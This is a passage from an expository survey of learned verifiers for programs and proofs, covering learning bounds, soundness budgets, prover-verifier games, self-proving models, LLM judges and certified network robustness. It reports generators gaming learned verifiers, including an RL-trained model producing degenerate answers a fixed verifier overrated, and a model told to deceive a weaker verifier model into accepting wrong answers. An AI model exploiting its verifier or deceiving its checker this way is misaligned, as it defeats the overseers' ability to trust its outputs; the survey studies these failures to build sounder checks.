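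The researchers are mainly thinking of arguments in ordinary language, but a problem can also be a program with a property, and a trace can be a proof. If the only possible trace is the one step "so the property holds", the setting becomes the learned verdict. For their main results, they assume that H contains a candidate h* that is always right.

They study three goals, which need very different numbers of examples:

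| What the chosen verifier must do | What the learner sees | Examples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge most random traces correctly | Random traces with the first fault marked | The logarithm of the number of candidates |
| On most problems, accept all reference solutions and nothing else | Random problems with all their reference solutions | The logarithm of the number of candidates |
| On most problems, accept most correct traces and no faulty ones | Random problems with one random correct trace each | The number of candidates itself |

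The first bound has a short proof. Write |H| for the number of candidates, and let the learner pick any candidate that makes no mistake on m random traces. Consider a candidate whose true error rate is at least ε. It gets all m traces right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad candidates, so the probability that any of them gets all m traces right is at most |H|e^(−εm). If we want this to be at most δ, we need

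m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With one candidate and δ = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule again. Each doubling of H adds only about 0.7/ε examples. If a verifier has 20 yes-or-no design choices, there are 1,048,576 candidates, and the learner needs about 1,700 examples to be 95 percent sure of an error rate below 1 percent. When H is infinite, a similar bound holds with ln|H| replaced by the *VC dimension* of H times the logarithm of the longest trace length. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the candidates can label in every possible combination of "yes" and "no".

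This guarantee holds only on average over traces from the training distribution. If a generator receives feedback that its fifth step is wrong, it will change that step and try again, and the new trace no longer comes from that distribution.

### What reference solutions buy

The second goal removes this weakness for most problems. An expert or an exact solver supplies every reference solution to each training problem. Balcan and colleagues assume that each problem has only a few reference solutions and that the set of possible steps is finite. The learner can then make its own faulty examples by following a reference solution up to some point and replacing the next step with one that no reference solution takes there.

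Any trace outside the reference set leaves it at some first step, so a candidate that rejects every such one-step departure rejects every trace outside the set for that problem. If the only reference solution has 10 steps, and 100 steps are possible at each point, rejecting 990 departures rules out nearly 10^20 other traces. The earlier proof then applies with problems in place of traces, so the number of examples needed stays the same. The guarantee holds even for traces written to fool the verifier, as long as the problem comes from the usual source.

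One drawback is that the verifier rejects correct solutions outside the reference set. This is serious for proofs about programs, which usually have endless variants. For the loop that keeps adding 7 to x, the remainder condition works just as well with "and x > 0" added, or with any other fact that stays true as the loop runs.

Such a verifier may also be as hard to learn as a solver. Balcan and colleagues point out that if each problem has one reference solution, anyone can use the verifier to find it by trying every possible first step, keeping the one the verifier accepts, and doing the same for each later step. In the example with 10 steps, this takes at most 1,000 checks. This doesn't work when there are too many possible steps to try, as when a single step sets every variable in a large formula.

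For a learned verdict, the second goal, accepting no faulty trace on most problems, adds nothing to the first. The only possible trace is "so the property holds", so meeting the second goal means being right about most programs.

### The price of never accepting an error

For the third goal, a problem may have any number of correct traces. The learner sees one randomly chosen correct trace per training problem and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all those left accept it. Since h* accepts every correct trace, it always remains, so the learner never accepts anything that h* rejects. The learner is therefore sound in the strict sense, for every trace on every problem. This would hold even with no examples, which the learner needs only to become more complete.

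This learner may need about |H| examples. The first proof had to account for |H| candidates, but this learner's behaviour depends on the whole set of candidates that remain, and there are 2^|H| possible sets. In the formula, ln|H| therefore becomes ln(2^|H|), or about 0.7|H|. About (0.7|H| + ln(1/δ))/(ηε) examples are enough for the verifier to accept all but a share η of the correct traces on all but a share ε of the problems.

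For some classes, no algorithm can do much better. Divide the traces into groups, and let candidate i reject only the traces in group i. A correct trace from group 5 then rules out only candidate 5. After |H|/4 examples, at least three quarters of the candidates remain, and a verifier that accepts half of the correct traces has to accept traces from many groups that don't appear in the examples. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a verifier is unsound with probability at least 1/3. With 1,048,576 candidates, |H|/4 is 262,144 examples, while 1,700 were enough for a 1 percent error rate.

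Intersection-closed classes avoid this problem. A class is *intersection-closed* if, for any two of its candidates, it also contains the candidate that accepts exactly the traces both accept. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, the class has one candidate for each subset of n axioms, and a candidate accepts a trace if every step is an axiom in its subset.

Twenty axioms again make 1,048,576 candidates, but a correct trace that uses axiom 5 now rules out the half of them that lack axiom 5. The learner only has to list the axioms it has seen in correct traces. It can add to this list at most 20 times, so the number of examples falls back to about log|H|. The class with groups is not intersection-closed, because the set of traces that candidates 5 and 6 both accept excludes two groups, while every candidate excludes just one.

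### Counting mistakes instead of error rates

All these sample sizes assume the problems come from a fixed source. *Verify to Amplify*, a 2026 sequel by the same four researchers and Kiriaki Fragkia, drops this assumption. Problems and traces arrive one at a time, in any order, and may depend on the learner's earlier answers. After each answer, the learner finds out the correct answer. Without a fixed source there is no error rate to bound, so the paper bounds the number of soundness and completeness mistakes.

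If soundness mistakes (accepting an incorrect item) and completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one) count equally, the learner can take a majority vote among the candidates that have been right so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong, and the learner drops them. It makes at most log2|H| mistakes, where H is the initial set of candidates, or 20 mistakes for 1,048,576 candidates. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects. If the item was correct, this may eliminate only one candidate, so the learner can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes.

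A simple class reaches this maximum. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 items is faulty, and candidate i rejects only item i. Until it finds the faulty item, a sound learner has to reject each new item, since that item might be the faulty one. When it finds out that an item was correct, it drops the corresponding candidate and accepts that item from then on. If the faulty item comes last, the learner has already made 999 completeness mistakes. A learner that may make one soundness mistake can accept every new item until it accepts the faulty one. It then finds out which candidate is right and makes no further mistakes.

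Which learner is better depends on the penalty for accepting a fault. *Verify to Amplify* also analyses learners that are penalized differently for soundness and completeness mistakes. In this example, the smallest total penalty a learner can guarantee is the penalty for one soundness mistake or for 999 completeness mistakes, whichever is smaller. Under SV-COMP's scoring, a wrong "holds" loses 32 points and a missed "holds" loses 2, so the learner should risk a soundness mistake whenever there are more than 17 candidates.

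### A budget for soundness mistakes

A middle option between strict soundness and equal treatment is to give the learner a *soundness budget* k, the number of soundness mistakes it may make. *Verify to Amplify* shows that the number of mistakes of both kinds the learner must expect in the worst case is the *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension* of H at budget k.

We can picture the dimension as a game in which an opponent presents an item, waits for the learner's answer, and declares that answer wrong. The opponent may continue as long as at least one candidate in H agrees with everything declared so far. The opponent's plan is a tree. Each node holds an item and has two branches, one for a wrong "yes" and one for a wrong "no". The dimension is the largest m for which some such tree has at least m mistakes on every complete path with at most k wrong "yes" answers.

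The paper proves that this number is exact. One algorithm makes at most m mistakes overall within a budget of k soundness mistakes, and no deterministic algorithm with the same budget can guarantee fewer mistakes overall. When the remaining candidates disagree on an item, the algorithm gives the answer that, if wrong, would leave the smaller dimension. A wrong "no" would leave the candidates that accept the item and keep the budget unchanged, while a wrong "yes" would leave the candidates that reject it and reduce the budget by one. Once the budget is zero, the algorithm rejects an item whenever any remaining candidate does.

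For any class of a million candidates, a general bound in the paper gives these limits:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The first permitted soundness mistake makes by far the largest difference. But these are upper limits. Permitting mistakes doesn't help at all for an intersection-closed class, such as the one with axioms, because the sound learner for that class is already as good as any other.

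Some infinite classes cannot be learned soundly. If the earlier example had infinitely many items, one of them faulty, a sound learner could go on rejecting correct items forever, while a learner with a budget of one would still make at most one mistake. *Verify to Amplify* analyses a geometric version in which each candidate corresponds to a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. A learner with a budget of d − 1 makes at most d − 1 mistakes, but with any smaller budget, the opponent can force an unlimited number.

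### From a verifier to a better generator

A verifier that makes few soundness mistakes can turn an unreliable generator into a reliable one. Suppose a model writes proofs of 20 steps, and each next step is correct with probability 1/2. It gets a whole proof right about once in a million attempts. If a verifier checks every step, the model can retry each step until the verifier accepts it. With a perfect verifier, 16 tries per step, or 320 in all, are enough by the paper's formula for a success rate of at least 99 percent. If the model runs out of tries, the system outputs "I don't know".

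With a learned verifier, the probability of a wrong proof is at most the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes on new problems. Completeness mistakes mostly cause more "I don't know" answers. The generator must have a reasonable chance of producing a correct next step after any correct beginning, as long as the verifier has made no mistake on that problem. Several generators can work together if at least one of them has this chance at each step.

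The learner trains the verifier by running the whole system on random problems. An expert labels the proposed steps, and the learner updates the verifier when it errs. Each update produces a new version, and the learner tests all the versions on fresh problems before choosing one. The result is again an average over problems from a fixed source, although the traces may now depend on the verifier's answers.

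Training on recordings of a perfect verifier is not enough. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a generator that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step. After that, half of its proposals are one particular wrong step that it almost never proposed before. The recordings never show this behaviour, because a perfect verifier never triggers it. A completeness mistake can therefore lead to a soundness mistake. After m recordings, a learner in this example must either reject a fixed share of correct steps or have a soundness error rate of at least about d/m, where d is the VC dimension. A learner that trains on the consequences of its own answers can reduce the rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

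### Which assumptions survive for programs?

Both papers assume that steps can be checked locally, meaning that the problem and the earlier steps determine whether the next step is correct. This is true of a formal proof about a self-contained program, but not if the program calls code whose source is missing. Even when the assumption holds, a step may be too large to judge. For example, the text of a program determines whether "so it terminates" is correct, but no procedure can decide this for every program. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but if they follow fixed formal rules, an exact checker can usually judge them, which leaves little to learn.

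Local correctness also doesn't guarantee progress. A trace can consist of true but weak statements, such as "x > 0" for the loop above, and never prove the assertion. This is a minor problem for programs because a checker can require the last step to be the property itself.

Perfect labels are harder to get. The strictly sound learner of the third goal trains only on correct traces. For a learned verdict, these are programs on which the property holds. Testing cannot identify them unless it covers every input, so a reliable "holds" label needs a proof, either from an existing verifier or from a person who built the program to be correct. This limits the training set to programs that someone can already verify. Labels that are easier to get, such as those Alon and David got from fuzzing, can be wrong.

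A single wrong label can destroy the guarantee. Suppose item 7 is the faulty one among the 1,000 items, but someone labels it correct. The learner drops candidate 7, the only right one, and may accept item 7 from then on. If it also sees accurate labels for the other 999 items, it has no candidates left, and the rule "accept if all remaining candidates accept", applied literally, accepts every item. An implementation could check for this contradiction and answer "unknown", but the check would not detect the wrong label while other candidates remain. *Verify to Amplify* leaves noisy labels as an open problem.

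The assumption that H contains a perfect verifier seems the hardest to defend. If the verifier must give the right verdict on every program, Rice's theorem rules out the assumption for any class of computable verifiers. Limiting the length of programs makes a perfect table of verdicts possible, but a class certain to contain this table is too large to learn. If M programs fit within the limit, there are 2^M possible tables. When every table is a candidate, the learner can't infer the verdicts on unseen programs from the ones it has seen, so it would have to see nearly all M programs.

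A smaller class is easier to learn, but it may not contain a perfect verifier. Suppose the property is memory safety, and each candidate is a list of permitted statements that accepts any program using only those. This class is intersection-closed, so it needs few examples. The statement `free(p)`, which releases a block of memory, appears in many correct programs, so every remaining candidate soon permits it. The learner will then accept a program that runs `free(p)` twice in a row, which is a memory error. The learner uses the algorithm that provably never accepts a faulty trace, but the proof assumes that h* is in H. Here it is not, because memory safety depends on the order of statements, which a list of permitted statements cannot express.

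Balcan and colleagues also extend the bounds for their first two goals to classes without a perfect candidate. The learner's error rate then comes within ε of the best candidate's, but the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The learned verifier may still be unsound if the best candidate itself accepts faulty programs. None of the twelve models that Mahmud tested on circuit designs was right about every module, so choosing among them could not produce a perfect verifier, however many examples were used.

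The assumption does hold when the traces are proofs in a fixed formal system, because a perfect checker for them exists and H can include it, but a programmer can then write that checker directly. A learner could instead imitate a conventional sound verifier with a time limit. That target is computable, and labeling examples requires only running the verifier. The copy might be much faster, but we can be sure it is sound only if it never answers "holds" where the original would not, and testing for that is subject to the same 3/n limit.

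## What happens when a generator searches for a learned verifier's mistakes?

The 3/n rule bounds how often a verifier errs on a single candidate. But many systems use a verifier to choose among candidates. A model writes N versions of a program or proof, and the system keeps one that the verifier accepts. If all N are faulty, the system returns a faulty result whenever the verifier wrongly accepts even one of them.

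Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one faulty candidate in 1,000, and a generator produces faulty candidates independently of one another. The verifier rejects all of them with probability 0.999^N, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999^N:

| Faulty candidates | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The verifier's error rate would have to be below about one in 20,000 to keep this chance below 5 percent at N = 1,000. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would require testing the verifier on about 58,000 faulty candidates with no mistakes. More generally, making no mistakes on n faulty candidates does not rule out an error rate at which a search through n new ones would succeed 95 percent of the time, because both calculations use (1 − p)^n.

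Correct candidates offset false acceptances only if they are common enough. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and about one in 1,000 faulty ones. Ten million candidates then yield about 1,000 correct acceptances and 10,000 false ones, so about 91 percent of the accepted candidates are faulty. Correct candidates are rarer for harder problems, so a learned verifier is least reliable on the hard problems where people would most like to use it.

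This is also the milder case, because the generator samples without feedback from the verifier. A generator trained on the verifier's answers produces more of whatever the verifier accepted before, including what it accepted by mistake.

### Keeping the candidate with the highest score

Some learned verifiers output a score, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, start with a simple model of this. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P its score, both bell-shaped with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

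G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is independent of P. Picking the highest P gives no information about Z, so the expected quality of the winner is ρ times its expected score. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 delivers half the improvement that a perfect one would. Because the top score grows very slowly with N, making up the difference takes roughly N^(1/ρ²) candidates, or N^4 when ρ = 0.5. (This formula is accurate only for very large N. For N up to 16, it overstated the number needed by as much as 24 times.)

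In this model, more candidates always help, though less than they should. Real learned verifiers can do worse because their errors follow patterns, unlike the random term Z.

Reddy M and Karmakar showed this with small programs. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden four-step target program, with each step chosen from six operations such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate's true reward was the share of eight input-output examples it matched when run. The learned verifier for each task was a linear model whose only inputs were the program's length and how often each operation and each adjacent pair of operations occurred. It was trained on 1,000 random programs labelled with their true rewards.

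With one random candidate, the average true reward was 0.079. When the system chose among N candidate programs by running them, the average rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When it chose by the learned verifier's score, the average true reward peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, even though the scores of the chosen programs kept rising. Choosing by the verifier's score achieved 64 percent of the reward from choosing by execution at N = 16, but only 13 percent at N = 2,048.

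Running the programs verifies them perfectly here only because the experiment counts a program as successful if it matches eight examples, even if it is wrong on other inputs.

True reward does not always fall as the search grows. In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, the linear verifier's true reward levelled off, measuring 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096. A stronger verifier, built from decision trees over 359 features, kept improving, reaching 0.357 at N = 4,096, but its share of what execution would have achieved fell from 94 to 59 percent. Before running this version, Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a collapse for the linear verifier, and they report that the prediction failed.

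They also tested language models as judges of Python code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 solutions per problem, and a judge scored each one without running it. With Haiku as the judge, the share of the available reward fell from 84 percent at N = 2 to 73 percent at N = 32 on one standard set of problems. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 86 to 82 percent, which could be due to chance.

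Selection can find a judge's mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive the judge. Among 32 ordinary solutions to a problem, the one Haiku overrated most scored an average of 0.53 above its true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Retraining on the candidates it chose

One remedy is to run the candidates that the verifier scores highest, add the results to its training data and retrain it. In the small experiment, each round drew 512 programs, ran the 32 with the highest scores and retrained the verifier. Over ten rounds, the true reward of the top-scoring programs rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with retraining and fell to 0.125 without it.

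The last experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the generator itself changes in response to the scores. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps to write Python programs, with four sources of reward. Two of the runs refitted the learned verifier every 25 steps, using labels for a tenth of the recent programs.

| Source of reward | Final score used in training | Final reward from running the tests |
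|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier, never retrained | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned verifier, retrained on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned verifier, retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The generator trained against the fixed verifier scored highest but wrote the worst programs. Its true reward reached 0.617 earlier in training, but it later wrote very short, degenerate answers that the verifier still rated highly. Retraining the verifier on test results prevented most of this decline. However, these are single runs, and something other than the verifier's errors may explain part of the decline, because even the generator rewarded by actual tests fell from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460.

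Retraining helps, but the retrained verifier still overrated the final programs by 0.13 on average. Its measured error on freshly run programs was almost uncorrelated with this overrating, so it did not provide the warning Reddy M and Karmakar had hoped for. Retraining is also not guaranteed to correct every mistake. The mistake bounds for learned verifiers assume that the class contains a perfect one, but a class of formulas that only count operations does not, because such formulas cannot distinguish "add 1, double, square, double" from reorderings that compute something else.

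For a property such as termination, retraining would also need proofs as labels, since test runs cannot cover every input.

### Soundness against every prover

Theoretical computer science has a standard way to require soundness under search. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with an efficient verifier, trying to convince it that a claim is true. The verifier may use random numbers. The system is sound if, for every false claim and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most some small s. The prover may know the verifier's code and search it for weaknesses, but it cannot predict the random numbers.

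Freivalds' test, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses as an example, shows how a verifier can limit its chance of error whichever false claim the prover chooses. Suppose the prover claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less computation than multiplying A and B again. If the claim is false, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of entry j makes entry i of Dr zero. The test therefore exposes any wrong C the prover chose with probability at least 1/2.

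Twenty independent vectors reduce the chance of a false acceptance to less than one in a million. A prover that makes 1,000 attempts, with fresh vectors each time, has less than a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding. Repeating the check does not help with a fixed learned verifier, because it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input.

Generate-and-check is the simplest case. The prover sends one certificate, and s is zero if the checker is correct, though even exact checkers can have bugs. A hand-written verifier needs a precise definition of correctness. Where none exists, some researchers have tried to train the verifier as well as the prover.

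### Training the verifier against a prover

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier's loss is low when it answers a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover's loss is low when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no".

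Whether this leads to a sound verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first, before anyone sees the question, its best strategy is one that still works after the prover adapts to it. Anil and colleagues prove that, with this order, the equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

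The theorem describes the outcome of perfect training. It assumes that the verifier can choose a sound and complete strategy, but doesn't show that gradient descent will find one. Anil and colleagues prove convergence only for a toy problem in which the prover can send only the correct bit or an uninformative message.

In a harder experiment, the networks had to decide the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99 percent. A verifier trained with a prover that was always helpful rejected none. (The tables label these figures "precision", but a precision of zero is impossible for a verifier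 that also accepts every true claim, as this one did. The captions call them "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

These measurements cover only two kinds of search. Anil and colleagues note that the verifier may accept some false proofs that are difficult to find.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the 2021 theorem depends on narrow restrictions on both players' strategies. Without those restrictions, a protocol can be an equilibrium without being a valid proof system, or a valid proof system without being an equilibrium. The paper's game allows several rounds of messages and uses a different loss, which depends on the input where the verifier does worst. If a problem has a valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits first.

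This result depends on the worst-case loss, which is very hard to minimise because a single input can determine it. Training uses only a sample of inputs and normally reduces the average loss instead. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that such training can be enough when the problem meets two regularity conditions, which they say do not always hold.

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test data. In one, GPT-4o acted as prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as verifier, deciding whether a Python program met a description in English. Half of the programs contained a small inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, the best protocols improved accuracy by around 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. They also sampled ten outcomes for each program to find the programs on which the verifier failed every time. Most protocols reduced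 the number of such programs, but none eliminated them. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

### Training only the prover

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the self-proving models described earlier, which have to prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. A model's *verifiability*, β, is the share of inputs from a given source on which it convinces the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right on at least a β − s share of those inputs.

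In their experiment, a model computes the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 48 and 18, the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair −1 and 3, because 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide the left side, which equals 6, so none can exceed 6. A model that answers 3 cannot prove it, because the left side is a multiple of 6 for any pair it offers. Here s is zero, so a search through any number of proposed proofs would find no false one that the verifier accepts.

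The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, tested on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

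All the failures here are completeness errors. After training on accepted proofs alone, the model answered correctly but without a valid proof on more than a third of the pairs. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to compute the proof by hand, to the training data nearly eliminated these failures. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples contained, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

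The guarantee that training will succeed is much weaker than the guarantee of soundness. Amit and colleagues prove that learning from accepted proofs reaches high verifiability if, among other conditions, the model's chance of reproducing those proofs is a concave function of its weights (roughly, a function with a single peak). They acknowledge that this concavity condition does not hold for neural networks in general. For reinforcement learning, they prove that each update points in the right direction on average, but not that training converges.

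Each model also learns only one task. The theory covers any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but someone still has to design a verifier for each problem.

### Language models as verifiers

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses the form of an interactive proof but trains neither model. One language model, the prover, defends an answer to a multiple-choice question with small claims. Another, the verifier, challenges the weakest claim, then accepts or rejects the answer. The paper states that soundness and completeness do not carry over to such models, so it measures how often accepted answers are right. With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the verifier accepted 43 percent of answers to 198 graduate-level science questions without revision, and 97.6 percent of those were right.

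That figure depends on the prover usually being right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in the same runs, the verifier accepted 83 of 153 correct first answers and 2 of 45 wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same but the prover were right only once in 100 questions, about 11 percent of accepted answers would be right.

The same paper tested provers that argue for wrong answers on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer to each of the 198 questions and had to defend a wrong one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as verifier. Haiku accepted 12 wrong answers, or 6.1 percent. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 percent. The difference could be due to chance. Even at the lower rate, a generator that submitted 20 independent false claims would get at least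 one accepted about 71 percent of the time. On harder questions, with Sonnet giving its honest answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones.

The paper also proves that a verifier that sometimes errs can be sound against every prover if it meets two conditions. It must carry out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim must pass a correctly executed check with probability at most q, where q is known. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If c is 0.9, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.55, and requiring six passes in a row reduces the chance of accepting it to below 5 percent.

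These limits must hold after every possible conversation and for every prover strategy. An average success rate does not establish them, so Haiku's 6.1 percent cannot serve as q. A language model could take part only if someone proved a limit on its errors for all provers, or if an exact tool, such as a proof checker, performed the decisive step.

Random checks of this kind are also poorly suited to claims about every run of a program, and the paper excludes such claims from its guarantees. Suppose a program reads one 64-bit number and fails on a single value. A randomly chosen test misses the fault with probability 1 − 1/2^64. Reaching 95 percent confidence that testing would catch the fault would take about 5.5 × 10^19 random tests, about three times the number needed to try every input once.

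## Can a network be built so that no setting of its weights makes it unsound?

A network that outputs the verdict itself can output a wrong one. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) instead has the network output a list of numbers. A fixed formula turns any such list into a true statement, though bad numbers make the statement weaker.

The program to verify is itself a neural network, an image classifier called the *predictor*. Altering every pixel slightly can change such a classifier's answer, so the property to prove is that no alteration up to some size ε changes the label. The predictor gives each label a score and picks the highest, so the property holds if every wrong label's score minus the right label's score stays at or below zero on all the altered images. To prove this, a verifier needs an upper bound on that difference.

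### One number, one bound

Networks of this kind consist mostly of weighted sums and the function ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want an upper bound on ReLU(x) − x. The true maximum is 1, at x = −1.

Write z for ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1. Now drop the requirement that z equals ReLU(x), let x and z vary independently within their ranges, and add a term that multiplies any mismatch by a number k. The expression to maximise becomes

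z − x + k(z − ReLU(x)).

It splits into (1 + k)z, which involves only z, and −x − k·ReLU(x), which involves only x. We can maximise the two parts separately and add the results:

| k | Maximum of the z part | Maximum of the x part | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All four bounds are correct, and so is the bound from any other k. When z equals ReLU(x), the mismatch is zero and the expression equals ReLU(x) − x for any k. The maximum over all pairs of x and z therefore includes every pair that can occur, along with some that cannot, so it is never below the true maximum. This fact is called *weak duality*, and k is a *dual variable*.

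We can prove the claim "at most 1.2" with any k from −2.2 to −0.8, such as −1, so a rough guess is good enough. With k = 0 the bound is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. No k proves the false claim "at most 0.9", because x = −1 and z = 0 make the expression equal to 1 for every k. If a network chooses k badly, the worst that can happen is that we fail to prove a true claim.

### From one unit to a classifier

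For a whole predictor, the calculation has four steps:

1. Starting from the range of each altered pixel, compute a range for every number inside the predictor, layer by layer.
2. Write down the score difference to maximise, together with the equations that link each layer's output to its input.
3. Drop these equations and add a mismatch term for each, with its own dual variable. Together the dual variables form a list, λ.
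4. Maximise the result. Each layer's numbers appear in separate terms, so this splits into small problems that have exact formulas.

The maximum, ζ(λ), is called the *dual function*. If ζ(λ) is zero or less for some λ, the property holds for every permitted alteration. Finding the largest score difference exactly is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Evaluating ζ for a given λ takes time proportional to the size of the network.

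Earlier work by several of the same researchers searched for a good λ separately for each image, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. But the searches for different images have much in common, so Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network to predict λ from the predictor's internal values and the correct label. They call this second network the verifier, although it only supplies certificates, which the formula for ζ then checks.

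*Predictor-verifier training* adjusts both networks at once to minimise the average of

(1 − κ)·ℓ + κ·log(1 + ζ),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bound. (As printed, the second term is undefined when ζ is −1 or less, so the code presumably uses a variant such as log(1 + e^ζ).) The verifier network learns to give tighter bounds, while the predictor becomes easier to verify. On two of the three datasets the researchers chose κ = 1, which removes the usual loss altogether. The predictor still learns to classify, because the bound also covers the unaltered image.

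In the results below, an error is an image that the predictor gets wrong, or would get wrong after some permitted alteration. An attack finds some of these errors, and the bound limits how many there can be.

| Images | Errors an attack found | Proved limit | Limit from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.87% | 4.44% | 5.82% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 33.14% | 37.56% | 40.67% |
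| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 67.28% | 73.33% | not tested |

The earlier method, by Kolter and Wong, took five hours to train on MNIST. Predictor-verifier training matched its result in six minutes on a slightly faster graphics card. A classifier trained only to resist attacks had an error rate of only 4.66 percent under attack on MNIST, but the proved upper bound on that rate was 100 percent, so the method could prove nothing useful about it.

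The verifier network contributed less than these results suggest. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested a verifier that always outputs zeros, which is equivalent to k = 0 above. With κ = 1 throughout, replacing the best trained verifier with zeros raised the limit from 4.44 to 5.00 percent on MNIST, from 41.5 to 45.9 percent on SVHN and from 70.8 to 72.2 percent on CIFAR-10.

### What later methods kept

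Later in 2018, largely the same team dropped the verifier network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained predictors with little more than the ranges from step 1. On MNIST, with the same size of alteration, the proved limit fell from 4.44 percent to 2.92 percent when computed from the ranges alone, and to 2.23 percent when computed by an exact solver. Such ranges are loose for an ordinary network, but training can shape the predictor until they become tight. Part of the gain may come from larger networks and more tuning, which the fast calculation made practical.

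Tools that verify finished networks can't rely on the predictor having adapted to them, so they still need good dual variables, which they usually compute for each problem instead of predicting. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input x ranges from a negative number to a positive one, the lower line is αx, and any α from 0 to 1 keeps it from rising above ReLU(x). For ReLU(x) − x on the range from −1 to 1, this gives a lower bound of α − 1. Setting α = 1 gives the true minimum, 0, while α = 0 gives a bound of only −1.

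These slopes are dual variables in another form. Xu and colleagues improve them with gradient steps, and since every intermediate α is valid, the bound is correct whenever the tool stops. Spending many steps on one problem is practical when verifying a finished network, but less so inside a training loop.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem, a technique called *branch and bound*. In the example with k = 0, the upper bound on ReLU(x) − x was 2. Splitting the range of x at zero gives an upper bound of 1 on each half. This is enough to prove the claim "at most 1.2", even with a poor k.

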